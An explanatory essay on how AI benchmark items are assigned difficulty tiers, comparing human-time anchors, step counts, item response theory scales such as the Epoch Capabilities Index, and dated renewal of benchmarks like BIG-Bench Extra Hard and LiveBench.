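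Doubling the time a task takes humans adds more difficulty for models at some task lengths than at others. METR's formula assumes that each doubling lowers the log of the odds of success by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that difficulty for models rose fairly steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A tier boundary at 10 minutes would separate tasks that are about equally hard for models.

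Human time doesn't capture some kinds of difficulty. METR's new version includes tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America reports that in one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Scoring an argument presumably takes much less than a week, so a model with a week-long horizon on software may still fail short tasks of a different kind. METR expects horizons to vary greatly between fields, and describes its older tasks as much "cleaner" than real work because they have clear success criteria that a program can check.

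### Whose time it is

Human time is expensive to measure. Nguyen and Fithian put the typical number of human attempts at about four per task, and some of these tasks take a professional many hours. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks, sometimes because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead. Cotra notes that the long tasks are more likely to have guessed times. Human times are therefore least reliable for the tasks used to measure the best models.

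Defenders can reply that people's time on a task has to be measured only once. A careful measurement can serve for years, while a pool of models has to be replaced as models improve. That seems right for short tasks and for contests, where the data are free. For tasks that take a month, measuring four people per task may never be practical, which would leave a choice between an estimate and no human anchor.

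Deciding which people to measure is harder. METR's workers have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, but they start each task without knowing the project. METR therefore advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and says its times probably overestimate what a professional needs in their usual job. The developers who rated SWE-bench Verified had in mind an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code, so the two benchmarks' times are not directly comparable.

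People also differ a lot in speed, even within a group of professionals. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data, treating human times as uncertain instead of exact. If those times were all wrong in the same direction by the typical spread between people, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be anything from about 5 to about 28 hours. Averaging only the successful attempts also makes tasks look shorter than they are, since people who gave up would mostly have needed longer. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, horizons rose by 28–47%. The workers' unfamiliarity with the projects makes tasks look longer than they are, and nobody knows whether the two biases cancel out.

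Much of this error doesn't affect measurements of the rate of progress. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, but the time it takes horizons to double stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that this doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task would affect it, however. For instance, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look too short compared with easier ones, and progress would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

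The same reasoning helps with tiers if they are wide. Each boundary in SWE-bench Verified is four times the previous one, so an error by a factor of 2.3 can move an item by at most one tier. If the tiers were narrower, an item's tier would depend mostly on who timed it. For individual items, "one to four hours" is probably about as precise as a human-time label should be.

### Items that no expert solved

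Timing people works only if some of them succeed. A cruder method is to ask whether any expert can solve an item. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes a benchmark of 99 questions about real biological data, such as which virus a patient has, given the genetic material in a sample. The answers come from independent evidence, like a laboratory test that identified the virus, rather than from an expert's analysis of the data, so the benchmark can include questions that no expert can answer.

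Anthropic gave each question to up to five experts and called it human-solvable if at least one of them got it right. Seventy-six questions met this standard. Anthropic checked the others, removed four that were faulty, and called the remaining 23 human-difficult. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 77.4% on the human-solvable questions and 23.5% on the human-difficult ones. Claude Mythos Preview scored highest on the human-difficult questions, at 30%.

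Opus 4.6's successes on the human-difficult questions were also more likely to be lucky. Each model tried every question five times. Of the human-solvable questions that Opus 4.6 got right at least once, it got 86% right at least four times. Of the human-difficult questions it got right at least once, it got 44% right at least four times and another 44% only once or twice. This is good evidence that the questions labelled human-difficult are hard for models too, although the figures for those questions rest on very few of them.

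The label depends on the size of the panel. Suppose each expert has a 30% chance of solving a question, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 83% with five experts but 51% with two. A question also gets the same label whether one of five experts solved it or all five did, so the "human-solvable" tier may cover a wide range of difficulty.

Anthropic concludes that Claude outperforms panels of five experts on some tasks. This is true of the 23 questions in this set, but the set includes only questions the panel failed, so the panel's score is zero by definition. That score understates the panel's ability, as happens with models used to filter benchmarks, and a new panel would probably solve a few of the questions. A fairer comparison would give new experts and the model the same questions and the same number of attempts.

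A more basic objection is that this kind of anchor can't distinguish between tasks beyond human ability. All 23 questions have the same label, even if some are slightly beyond the experts and others far beyond them. Some may be impossible. To guard against impossible questions, Anthropic made each question writer submit an analysis showing that the relevant signal is in the data, on the principle that checking an answer is easier than finding it. But Anthropic acknowledges that when neither people nor models have solved a question, nobody can be certain that it has a findable answer. People who favour human anchors could use experts' estimates instead, as FrontierMath does, but a guess about how long a task would take someone who can't do it is a weak anchor.

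### Steps and cognitive demands

Benchmark designers can also grade difficulty by features of the task, most commonly the number of steps in a solution, without waiting for anyone to succeed or fail. *AIDABench* (Yang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) sorts 603 office tasks this way, including answering a question from a spreadsheet, drawing a chart and producing a cleaned-up file. A task is easy if an expert's solution takes up to 6 steps, medium if it takes 7 to 12, and hard if it takes 13 or more.

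| Tier | Expert steps | Share of tasks | Top score, best of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | up to 6 | 29.5% | 87.0 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Medium | 7–12 | 49.4% | 71.3 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Hard | 13 or more | 21.1% | 50.5 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

All eleven models that Yang and colleagues tested scored lower on medium tasks than on easy ones, and lower still on hard ones. This is to be expected, partly because errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete 86% of five-step tasks, 74% of ten-step tasks and 63% of fifteen-step tasks. At 90% per step, the figures are 59%, 35% and 21%. Weaker models should therefore lose more as tasks get longer, and the weakest model on AIDABench did, falling from 64.4 on easy tasks to 12.4 on hard ones. The calculation is rough, since real steps vary in difficulty and models sometimes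 notice their mistakes. On the questions about Indian financial regulation, most models' scores did not follow the labels. Step counts probably work better on AIDABench because a model has to carry out the operations by running code and can't just recall the answer.

One objection to counting steps is that the number depends on the solution. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 takes 99 additions, or one multiplication and one division for someone who knows the formula. Models often solve problems differently from people. On BioMysteryBench, Anthropic found cases where the experts used algorithms or databases to identify features of the data, while Claude recognised the pattern. Counting the experts' steps would have made those questions seem harder for Claude than they were.

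The usual reply is to adopt a convention. Yang and colleagues, for example, count the operations in an expert's solution. This makes the label stable but somewhat arbitrary, because another expert might divide the work differently. Counting the steps in the shortest possible solution would be less arbitrary, but nobody can be sure they have found that solution, and the label would have to change whenever someone found a shorter one.

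Step counts also don't capture what makes a step hard. In 83.9% of the chart tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on AIDABench, the error was garbled non-English text, usually because the plotting software used a font that lacked the right characters. A two-step chart with Chinese labels may be harder for this model than a ten-step chart with English ones. This error has little to do with reasoning, and a suitable font would fix it.

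Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, replaced the single count with a profile of what each item demands. Their method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), has 18 scales, each with written descriptions that define its levels from 0 to 5 or more. Some scales cover abilities such as attention, logical reasoning or working out what other people think. Others cover knowledge of a field, or features such as how unusual the item is. Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to about 16,000 items from 20 existing benchmarks.

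One item may need an obscure fact about chemistry, while another needs a long chain of deductions from common knowledge. Both might be labelled "hard" under a single difficulty rating, but ADeLe would give the first a high level for knowledge and the second a high level for reasoning. A model's ability on each scale is the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of success, much like METR's time horizon but in levels instead of minutes. Evaluators can then see, for example, that a model is strong on knowledge and weak on reasoning, and predict which new items it will fail.

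People would take far too long to rate 16,000 items on 18 scales, so Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o do it, following the written descriptions. The levels therefore depend on how GPT-4o reads an item, though not on which models pass it. GPT-4o may underrate the reasoning a problem requires if it fails to see why the problem is hard, and a later model might give the same item a different level. Anyone who changes the rater would need a set of items with agreed levels to check that the new rater applies the scale in the same way.

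## The view that difficulty should be estimated on one scale from many models

A pass rate depends on which models were tested. If weak models pass half the items in one benchmark and strong models pass half the items in another, the second benchmark is harder even though the pass rates are equal. Supporters of a joint estimate agree that model results are the right evidence about difficulty, but want to correct for the models' ability. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an item's difficulty should depend on both how many models fail it and how capable those models are.

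The correction comes from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for human exams. Examiners face the same problem when two classes sit different exams. If the exams share some questions, examiners can use the results on those questions to see which class is stronger and work out which exam was harder.

### The one-parameter model

If a model has a chance $P$ of getting an item right, its odds of success are $P/(1-P)$. The simplest IRT model assumes that the log of these odds is the model's ability $\theta$ minus the item's difficulty $b$:

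$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta - b.$$

Solving for $P$ gives

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\theta-b))}.$$

A model has a 50% chance of succeeding on an item when its ability equals the item's difficulty. Both are measured in logits, and each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. The example below uses three invented models and two invented items.

| Model | Ability | Chance on item E (difficulty 0) | Chance on item F (difficulty 2) |
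|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −1 | 27% | 5% |
| Middling | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| Strong | 3 | 95% | 73% |

F is 2 logits harder than E for every model in the table, but a rule based on pass rates could put both items in the same tier. If only the weak and middling models try E, and only the middling and strong models try F, each item has an average pass rate of 50%. When we subtract a model's log-odds on F from its log-odds on E, the model's ability cancels out, leaving the difference between the two difficulties.

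In practice, nobody knows the models' abilities or the items' difficulties beforehand, so a program searches for the values of both that make the observed passes and failures most likely. This works even if most models have tried only some of the items, provided that enough models share items with others, as the middling model does here.

Joint estimation adds less when every model attempts every item equally often. The one-parameter model then ranks the items in the same order as their failure rates and changes only the spacing between them. Joint estimation is therefore most useful when different models have taken different tests, or for comparing items graded by different pools of models.

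The spacing between scores can matter too. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, points out that a plain average treats all items as interchangeable and gives only an order, whereas IRT provides a unit of measurement. A rise from 50% to 60% is 0.4 logits, and a rise from 89% to 99% is 2.5. The unit depends on assumptions about how ability and difficulty combine, and these may be wrong.

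The estimates still come from models' failures, so one might object that they are as circular as the tiers in LongBench Pro. In *EIP*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues accept the circularity and call it "the core design". Their method raises a question's difficulty score when competent models fail it, raises a model's competency score when it solves difficult questions, and repeats the two steps until the scores settle. On 30 models and 35,550 questions, this took 0.006 seconds, compared with half an hour for a one-parameter IRT model. The IRT model answers the objection better, though, because it makes predictions that can fail. If F were much harder than E for some models and easier for others, no choice of abilities and difficulties would fit the results.

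### Discrimination and guessing

Some items separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others. The two-parameter model allows for this by giving each item a discrimination $a$:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-a(\theta-b))}.$$

A model whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty passes 88% of the time if the item's discrimination, $a$, is 2, but only 62% of the time if $a$ is 0.5. Low discrimination often indicates a bad item. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, found that many low-discrimination items had wrong answer keys.

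If two items differ in discrimination, which one is harder can depend on the model's ability. Suppose item G has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 0.5, and item H has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2. A model with an ability of −1 passes G 38% of the time and H 5% of the time. A model with an ability of 2 passes G 73% of the time and H 95% of the time. H is therefore harder than G for the weaker model but easier for the stronger one. The one-parameter model rules out such reversals by giving every item the same discrimination, so its single order of difficulty is partly an assumption.

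On multiple-choice items, even a model that knows nothing will sometimes be right. The three-parameter model adds a floor $c$, which is 0.25 for blind guessing among four options. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, also add a ceiling $d$, which they call feasibility, for items that even very able models sometimes miss:

$$P = c + \frac{d-c}{1+\exp(-a(\theta-b))}.$$

Adding parameters improves the fit but requires more data. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that on most parts of its data three parameters fit better than two, and two better than one. Sun and colleagues penalised each extra parameter and found that one was enough for 21 of their 25 benchmarks. On the other four, the two-parameter fits had numerical problems. Most of their estimates used only 12 models, so these results may reflect the amount of data more than the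 items.

Zhou and colleagues also had 12 models, and estimated four numbers for each of 41,871 items. Twelve pass-or-fail results per item are very little evidence for four numbers. When they refitted their model on random subsets of the items, the new difficulties correlated with the originals at 0.74 to 0.95. But every refit used the same 12 models, so the correlations don't measure how much the difficulties would change with a different pool of models.

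### Why the scale needs an anchor

Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change any prediction, because predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary. In models with a discrimination parameter, the unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every discrimination doesn't change the predictions either. The zero and unit of a temperature scale are also arbitrary, and Celsius set them by fixing two points.

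A rule such as "difficult means above 2" is meaningless until 0 and 1 are defined. Sun and colleagues set each benchmark's easiest item to 0 and its hardest to 1. This is fine for studying how items are spread within a benchmark, but items at 0.5 on a school-level test and on an olympiad-level test may not be equally hard. Tiers that apply across benchmarks need a scale on which 0 and 1 mark the same difficulty for every benchmark.

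### One scale for whole benchmarks

Results for individual items are often unavailable, but almost everyone publishes total scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, therefore treats a whole benchmark much as IRT treats an item. Its equation is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b))},$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and the slope $\alpha_b$ reflects how widely the difficulty of its items varies. If the items are all about equally hard, models go from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything within a short stretch of capability, and the slope is steep.

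The three invented benchmarks from the start show what this adds to the threshold rule. Their top scores rose from 22% to 75% (A), 55% to 88% (B) and 84% to 95% (C), or by 2.4, 1.8 and 1.3 logits. Suppose one model held all three top scores at release and a better model held them all a year later. The three rises then reflect the same gain in capability, so the differences between them must come from the slopes. If A's slope is 1, B's is 0.76 and C's is 0.54. With the first model's capability set at 0, the difficulties are about 1.3 for A, −0.3 for B and −3.0 for C. These difficulties stay the same after the year's progress, and A is still the hardest.

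The real data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. An old benchmark and a very recent one may have no models in common, but they can still be placed on the same scale if each shares some models with a benchmark released between them. To keep these links strong, the researchers left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They anchored the scale by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

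On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67, and benchmarks became harder over the same period. The fit agrees fairly well with METR's measurements of human time. A line through the two sets of results gives time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. METR's own figure for GPT-5 was 2 hours and 17 minutes.

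When models quickly saturate a benchmark, top scores cannot show whether progress has sped up or the benchmark has a steep slope. A common scale also helps here because the joint fit estimates slopes separately, which makes a change in the pace of progress easier to see. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates such a change to April 2024, after which the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast.

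### Why new benchmarks look too hard

The Rosetta Stone paper acknowledges that its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high. Few models do well on a new benchmark, so most scores lie on the flat part of the curve, where large differences in difficulty produce almost no difference in score.

We can see the size of the problem by solving the equation for difficulty. At a slope of 1,

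$$D = C - \log\frac{s}{1-s},$$

where $s$ is the score. For a model of known capability, a score of 1% instead of 2% raises the estimated difficulty by 0.70 logits. A score of 50% instead of 51% raises it by 0.04. On a benchmark of 100 items, each of these changes is a single answer. Near the bottom of the scale, then, one lucky answer can move the estimate by more than the best models improve in a year.

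This explains why the estimates are imprecise, but imprecise estimates could be too low as often as too high. The selection effect that shash42 described is one reason to expect them to be too high, since the fit counts bad luck in a new benchmark's first scores as difficulty. Models may also fail at first because of the test set-up, for example by giving answers in the wrong format, and the fit would count those failures as difficulty too.

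A label based on the joint scale is therefore least reliable on the day a benchmark comes out, which is when a tier set at release is fixed. The label should stabilize as models begin to score between about 10% and 90%. A threshold tier, by contrast, is accurate on the first day and becomes less accurate over time.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains a continuously updated version of this work, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150, and the scale has no maximum. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Epoch AI also publishes a curve for each benchmark that shows the expected score of a model with a given ECI.

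These curves could replace tiers. Instead of labelling a benchmark "difficult", a catalogue could state the ECI at which a model should score 50% on it. If that figure were 160, a reader could see that the benchmark was well beyond GPT-5 and roughly level with the best models of autumn 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports ECI scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark's figure would stay the same as newer models surpassed it.

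The main drawback is that newcomers can't interpret a score like 166. Epoch AI acknowledges this and offers a comparison: when the index launched, 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. By that rule, the 16 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra would multiply the horizon by about nine, to 21 hours. The Information reported a working week for models such as GPT-6 Astra, which is about twice as long. Both figures are rough, but anyone who converts ECI into human time should probably recheck the conversion from time to time.

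Gemini 3 Pro, a 2025 model, has an ECI score of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the intervals for newer models are as wide, a two-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better. Companies have nevertheless begun to use this kind of measure in safety documents. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's safety report for those models, has a section on an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index".

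### How items are spread within a benchmark

A benchmark's total score doesn't show how difficult its individual items are, and two benchmarks with the same average difficulty can have very different mixes of easy and hard items. Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science and other fields. For most of them, they ran 12 models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size), chosen to cover the whole range of a public leaderboard. For four benchmarks of agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions, they used published results from stronger commercial models.

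They then measured how far each benchmark was from an even spread of difficulty, using the average distance its items would have to move along the 0-to-1 scale to be evenly spaced. This distance was at least 0.10 for 10 of the 25 benchmarks, and highest for ScienceQA, at 0.178. An uneven spread gives some levels of difficulty more weight in the total score than others, so it can affect which model scores highest. Suppose that the gap between two models changes by at most 5 percentage points for every tenth of the scale. On MATH-500, where the distance is 0.164, the gap in total scores could then differ by up to 8 points from the gap on an evenly spread test.

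Sun and colleagues recommend an even spread when there is no reason to prefer another target. They have some evidence that it helps. When they removed items from eight mathematics benchmarks to even out the spread, each benchmark's ranking of the models agreed better with the ranking from the other seven. The average correlation rose from 0.89 to 0.93, while removing the same number of items at random barely changed it. Most benchmarks improved only slightly, and with 12 models, a few models swapping places in the ranking can account for that. The large gain was on Minerva-Math, where the correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.79.

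They also looked for coverage gaps, stretches of the scale that contain no items. In eight benchmarks the largest gap covered at least a tenth of the scale. Some of these gaps are to be expected in a short test. Thirty items placed at random between 0 and 1, with one at each end, would have a largest gap of about 0.14 on average. The largest gap among the 30 problems from the 2026 AIME was 0.119. But HumanEval, a coding test, has 164 items and a largest gap of 0.165, nearly five times the size expected from random placement.

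Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only within a gap, no amount of repeated testing is guaranteed to detect the improvement. The proof is sound, but this worst case cannot occur under the one-parameter model used to find the gaps. In that model, greater ability raises the chance of success at every level of difficulty, so the improvement would also show up on items on either side of the gap. Gaps are therefore a serious problem only if real progress is more uneven than that model allows. They can even be useful for drawing tiers, since a boundary placed in a gap has no items close enough to cross it by chance.

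To fill the gaps, the researchers built BenchFill, which uses a language model to rewrite existing items with difficulties near the middle of a gap as slightly harder or easier ones. The original 12 models then attempt each new item. Because their abilities are already known, the program can place the item on the existing scale without refitting everything else. It uses the best results as examples for further rewriting, for up to eight rounds, and human experts check the final item. Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined length of their three largest gaps by 33% on average, compared with the 35% that three perfectly placed items would have achieved.

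### Matching items to models

An item tells us most about a model when the result is in doubt. In the two-parameter model, the amount it tells us, called its Fisher information, is

$$I = a^2 P(1-P).$$

An item provides the most information about a model's ability when the model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. With a discrimination of 1, an item at the model's level provides 0.25 units of information, and an item 3 logits easier provides 0.045. Between five and six of the easier items would provide as much information as the one at the model's level.

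Hofmann and colleagues used this to build an adaptive test, like exams that give a candidate a harder question after a right answer. They estimated the difficulty and discrimination of items in six benchmarks from the results of 102 models. For each new model, their program picks the most informative item, updates its estimate of the model's ability, and repeats. They tested it on six models at many points during training, and checked how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. With 10 items, the prediction was off by an average of 10 places using adaptive selection and 20 using random selection. With 500 items, the errors were 8.3 and 9.1 places, so adaptive selection mainly reduces the number of items needed.

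The adaptive test also avoids many faulty items, because they tend to have low discrimination. Random selections of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, while adaptive selections contained 0.01. The test can also detect progress that a plain score misses. Late in one model's training, its HellaSwag accuracy had levelled off while its estimated ability continued to rise, probably because the adaptive test gave it more of the hard items on which it was still improving.

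Zhou and colleagues use a related quantity, "local efficiency headroom", to judge which items will be useful for future models. It is the slope of an item's curve at the ability of the best model tested. With a discrimination of 1 and no guessing, it equals $P(1-P)$. If the best model has an ability of 3, an item with a difficulty of 1 has a headroom of 0.10. Once a model with an ability of 5 is tested, the item's headroom falls to 0.02.

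Local headroom can be low even when ordinary headroom is high. An item with a difficulty of 7 has a local headroom of 0.02 for a model with an ability of 3, even though the model almost always fails it. A low value can mean that an item is far too easy or far too hard for the model, and one needs the item's difficulty to know which.

In the 11 benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues examined, low difficulty estimates seemed to mean that the items were too easy. Few items had a difficulty above 1, while the ability of the best models, such as DeepSeek-V3, was well above 3. But their four-parameter model can account for an item that strong models fail by giving it either a high difficulty or a low ceiling. Science benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond had low ceilings, which the researchers attribute to vague or flawed questions. If some of those questions are sound but very hard, their true difficulties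 are higher than the estimates.

### Whether one number is enough

A single scale is clearly wrong in detail, because it assumes that a model which is better at one thing is better at everything. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on a version of the ECI based on mathematics and 164 on one based on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 on software engineering, so each model leads in one field. The Rosetta Stone paper found a similar pattern in earlier models. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken. A mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark with the same estimated difficulty will therefore not be equally hard for either company's models.

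Supporters of a single scale usually reply that one number still predicts most scores quite well. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, it accounted for 81% of the variation between models on average. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which a catalogue could use to set its tiers.

Attempts to fit several dimensions at once have mostly failed. Sun and colleagues could not get stable results with two or three dimensions, and Hofmann and colleagues got worse results with several. These failures don't show that ability has only one dimension, since 12 models are too few to reveal more. Hofmann and colleagues also got worse results when they put all six of their benchmarks on one scale, so they gave each benchmark its own. That counts against using one scale for individual items from many tests, even if a single scale works for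 total scores.

One scale may also leave out abilities that few benchmarks measure. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Estimates that move when new models arrive

Every new result can change every estimate, because the program fits all the estimates together. Epoch AI warns that a model's ECI may shift slightly even if nobody has retested the model, and that Epoch may revisit the two anchor points. A critic could object that difficulty estimates still drift under this method, but for a different reason.

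The shifts have been small so far. When the Rosetta Stone researchers added about 100 older results, GPT-5 moved from 2.65 to 2.61 and GPT-4 from 1.60 to 1.62. Dropping benchmarks at random changed the estimated rate of progress only moderately, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. Sun and colleagues left out each of their 12 models in turn, and the new item difficulties had an average correlation of 0.99 with the old ones. Adding a model much stronger than the others, as happens when a new generation comes out, would be a more severe test than leaving one out.

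The choice of benchmarks also affects the result for reasons unrelated to difficulty. If somebody splits a benchmark into two similar halves and enters both, it counts twice in the Rosetta Stone fit, although the questions are the same. A tier based on such a fit should therefore come with the date of the fit and a list of its benchmarks.

### Items that every model fails

If every model fails an item, the data put no upper limit on its difficulty. Raising the estimate always makes the failures slightly more likely, so the best-fitting difficulty is infinite. Programs avoid this by assuming in advance which difficulties are plausible. This assumption, called a prior, then largely determines the estimated difficulty.

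For example, suppose 12 models with an ability of 0 each fail an item once. If the prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, as in the work of Sun and colleagues, the most probable difficulty is 1.8. If the standard deviation is 2, it is 2.8, even though the item and the models are the same.

Hofmann and colleagues note that all the items no model has solved effectively get the same maximum difficulty. A new model that is better than all the earlier ones will quickly reach these items, and the adaptive test then has no basis for choosing among them. They recommend refitting regularly with new results. Until then, the difficulty given to such an item is best labelled as a minimum. Epoch AI is similarly cautious with its indices for particular fields, and gives a model a score only if it has between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks.

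This weakness matters most for the hardest benchmarks, where people most want a reliable label. If every model fails two problems, a joint estimate can't separate them, but a human anchor still can if one takes an expert a day and the other takes a month.

### Item parameter drift

Joint estimation assumes that an item's difficulty stays the same while models improve. In human testing, psychologists call a change in difficulty item parameter drift, which can happen when a question leaks or schools start to teach the topic. Drift is likely with language models too, because benchmark questions end up in training data and a new training method may help much more with one kind of item than with another.

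Some drift can't be detected from test results alone. If every item became one logit easier for new models because all the answers had leaked, the results would look exactly as if the models had gained one logit of ability, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Drift is detectable only when it is uneven, with some items becoming easier relative to others.

The Rosetta Stone paper checks for one kind of uneven drift. If developers train their models for the benchmarks they advertise, those benchmarks should become easier relative to the rest. The paper compares capabilities estimated from benchmarks that leading developers had reported with capabilities estimated from the other benchmarks. The reported benchmarks gave estimates 0.12 units higher, or two to three months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced similar differences. This is mildly reassuring about whole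 benchmarks but is little evidence about individual items.

Studies of how item difficulties change between generations of language models seem scarce. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, the closest recent work, compares the order of item difficulties across translated versions of benchmarks and looks for items that behave differently in one language even after allowing for overall difficulty. The same method would work for generations of models. Researchers could estimate difficulties separately from, say, the models of 2024 and those of 2026, line up the two scales using items whose answers have stayed private, and look for items whose difficulty has changed. If the answers to the items used to line up the scales had leaked, the resulting gains would look like progress.

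## The view that tiers should be dated and renewed

Every way of setting difficulty tiers needs upkeep. Joint estimates shift when new models arrive, human anchors stop working when there are no tasks long enough for the best models, and tiers based on model results go out of date. Supporters of renewal therefore attach a date and the names of the reference models to each tier. A label such as "difficult for GPT-5 in August 2025" stays true if it was true then, whereas "difficult" alone can become false within months. The dated label still becomes less useful as people stop using GPT-5, so someone also has to renew the tier on a schedule.

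There are three ways to renew a tier. Relabelling keeps the items and reassigns their tiers using newer models' results. Replacing keeps the tier's definition and brings in harder items that meet it. Regenerating draws new items from a program with adjustable settings. In the invented example, benchmark A's top score rose from 22% to 75% in a year. Relabelling would change it from difficult to easy. Replacing its items until the best model again scored below 30% would keep it difficult. If a program had generated the items, the benchmark's owners could try to do the same by changing the program's settings.

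Relabelling requires the fewest resources, because it only involves running newer models on old items. For LongBench Pro, for instance, it would mean choosing fifteen new models and applying the same rule to the same 1,500 items. Old and new scores would remain comparable. But relabelling can't create headroom, and more items end up in the easy tier as models improve.

Testers usually retire a benchmark once it is saturated. Vals AI, a company that tests models, has archived *LiveCodeBench* for this reason and no longer runs it on new models. On 1 September 2026, its page for the benchmark showed the top three models within about one point of each other, at 90.52%, 89.78% and 89.48%.

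### From BIG-Bench Hard to BIG-Bench Extra Hard

BIG-Bench, released in 2022, contains more than 200 language tasks, and BIG-Bench Hard, released the same year, is a subset of 23 of them. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), which used the subset, lists the rules for choosing it. The makers dropped every task on which the best reported model had beaten the average human rater. They also dropped tasks with no human results, fewer than 103 examples, more than three subtasks, or answers that were not multiple-choice and could not be marked by exact match. "Hard" therefore meant that models trailed the average rater, even if people found the task easy.

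By early 2025 the best models scored above 90% on this subset. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) attributes these scores partly to the tasks. Most needed only a few steps of reasoning, and some had shortcuts. In one task, which asked for the shape produced by a set of drawing commands, three "line" commands always meant a triangle.

The makers of the new benchmark replaced each of the 23 tasks as follows:

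1. They wrote a new task that tested similar reasoning but had longer inputs, more steps, fewer shortcuts and a lower chance of a lucky guess.
2. They ran two reference models on it, both from Google's Gemini family.
3. If either model scored 70% or more, they made the task harder and ran the models again.
4. They stopped when both models scored below 70%.

This rule limits how easy a task can be but not how hard, so a task that both models always failed would also qualify. The rule also changed the definition of "hard" from a comparison of models with people in 2022 to a comparison of two models with a fixed score in 2025. A tier's definition can change in a replacement even if its name stays the same, so the definition should be published along with the date.

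When BIG-Bench Extra Hard was released, the best model scored 44.8% on the headline measure, a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to a model's worst tasks. The best plain average was 54.2%, and this is the figure to compare with later results. Google reports 74.4% for Gemma 4 31B, a model that anyone can download, and 19.3% for Gemma 3 27B, its predecessor of similar size. Gemma 4 31B ranks first on LLM Stats' leaderboard for the benchmark, but the leaderboard covers only nine models, so the true top score is probably higher. With cut-offs at 30% and 70%, the benchmark was medium at release and is now easy.

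### Renewing a benchmark a sixth at a time

BIG-Bench Hard went more than two years without a successor. White, Dooley and colleagues (2025) planned to update their benchmark, *LiveBench*, every month. It had 1,000 questions in 18 tasks, covering mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions. Each update replaces a sixth of the questions on average, so the whole benchmark turns over about every six months. They mainly replace the oldest tasks and those on which models currently score highest, and they keep new questions private for a month.

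They also loosely aim for the best models to score between 30% and 70% on each task. Unlike the rule for BIG-Bench Extra Hard, this target excludes tasks that are too hard as well as those that are too easy. The top score at publication was 64.7%, from OpenAI's o1-preview.

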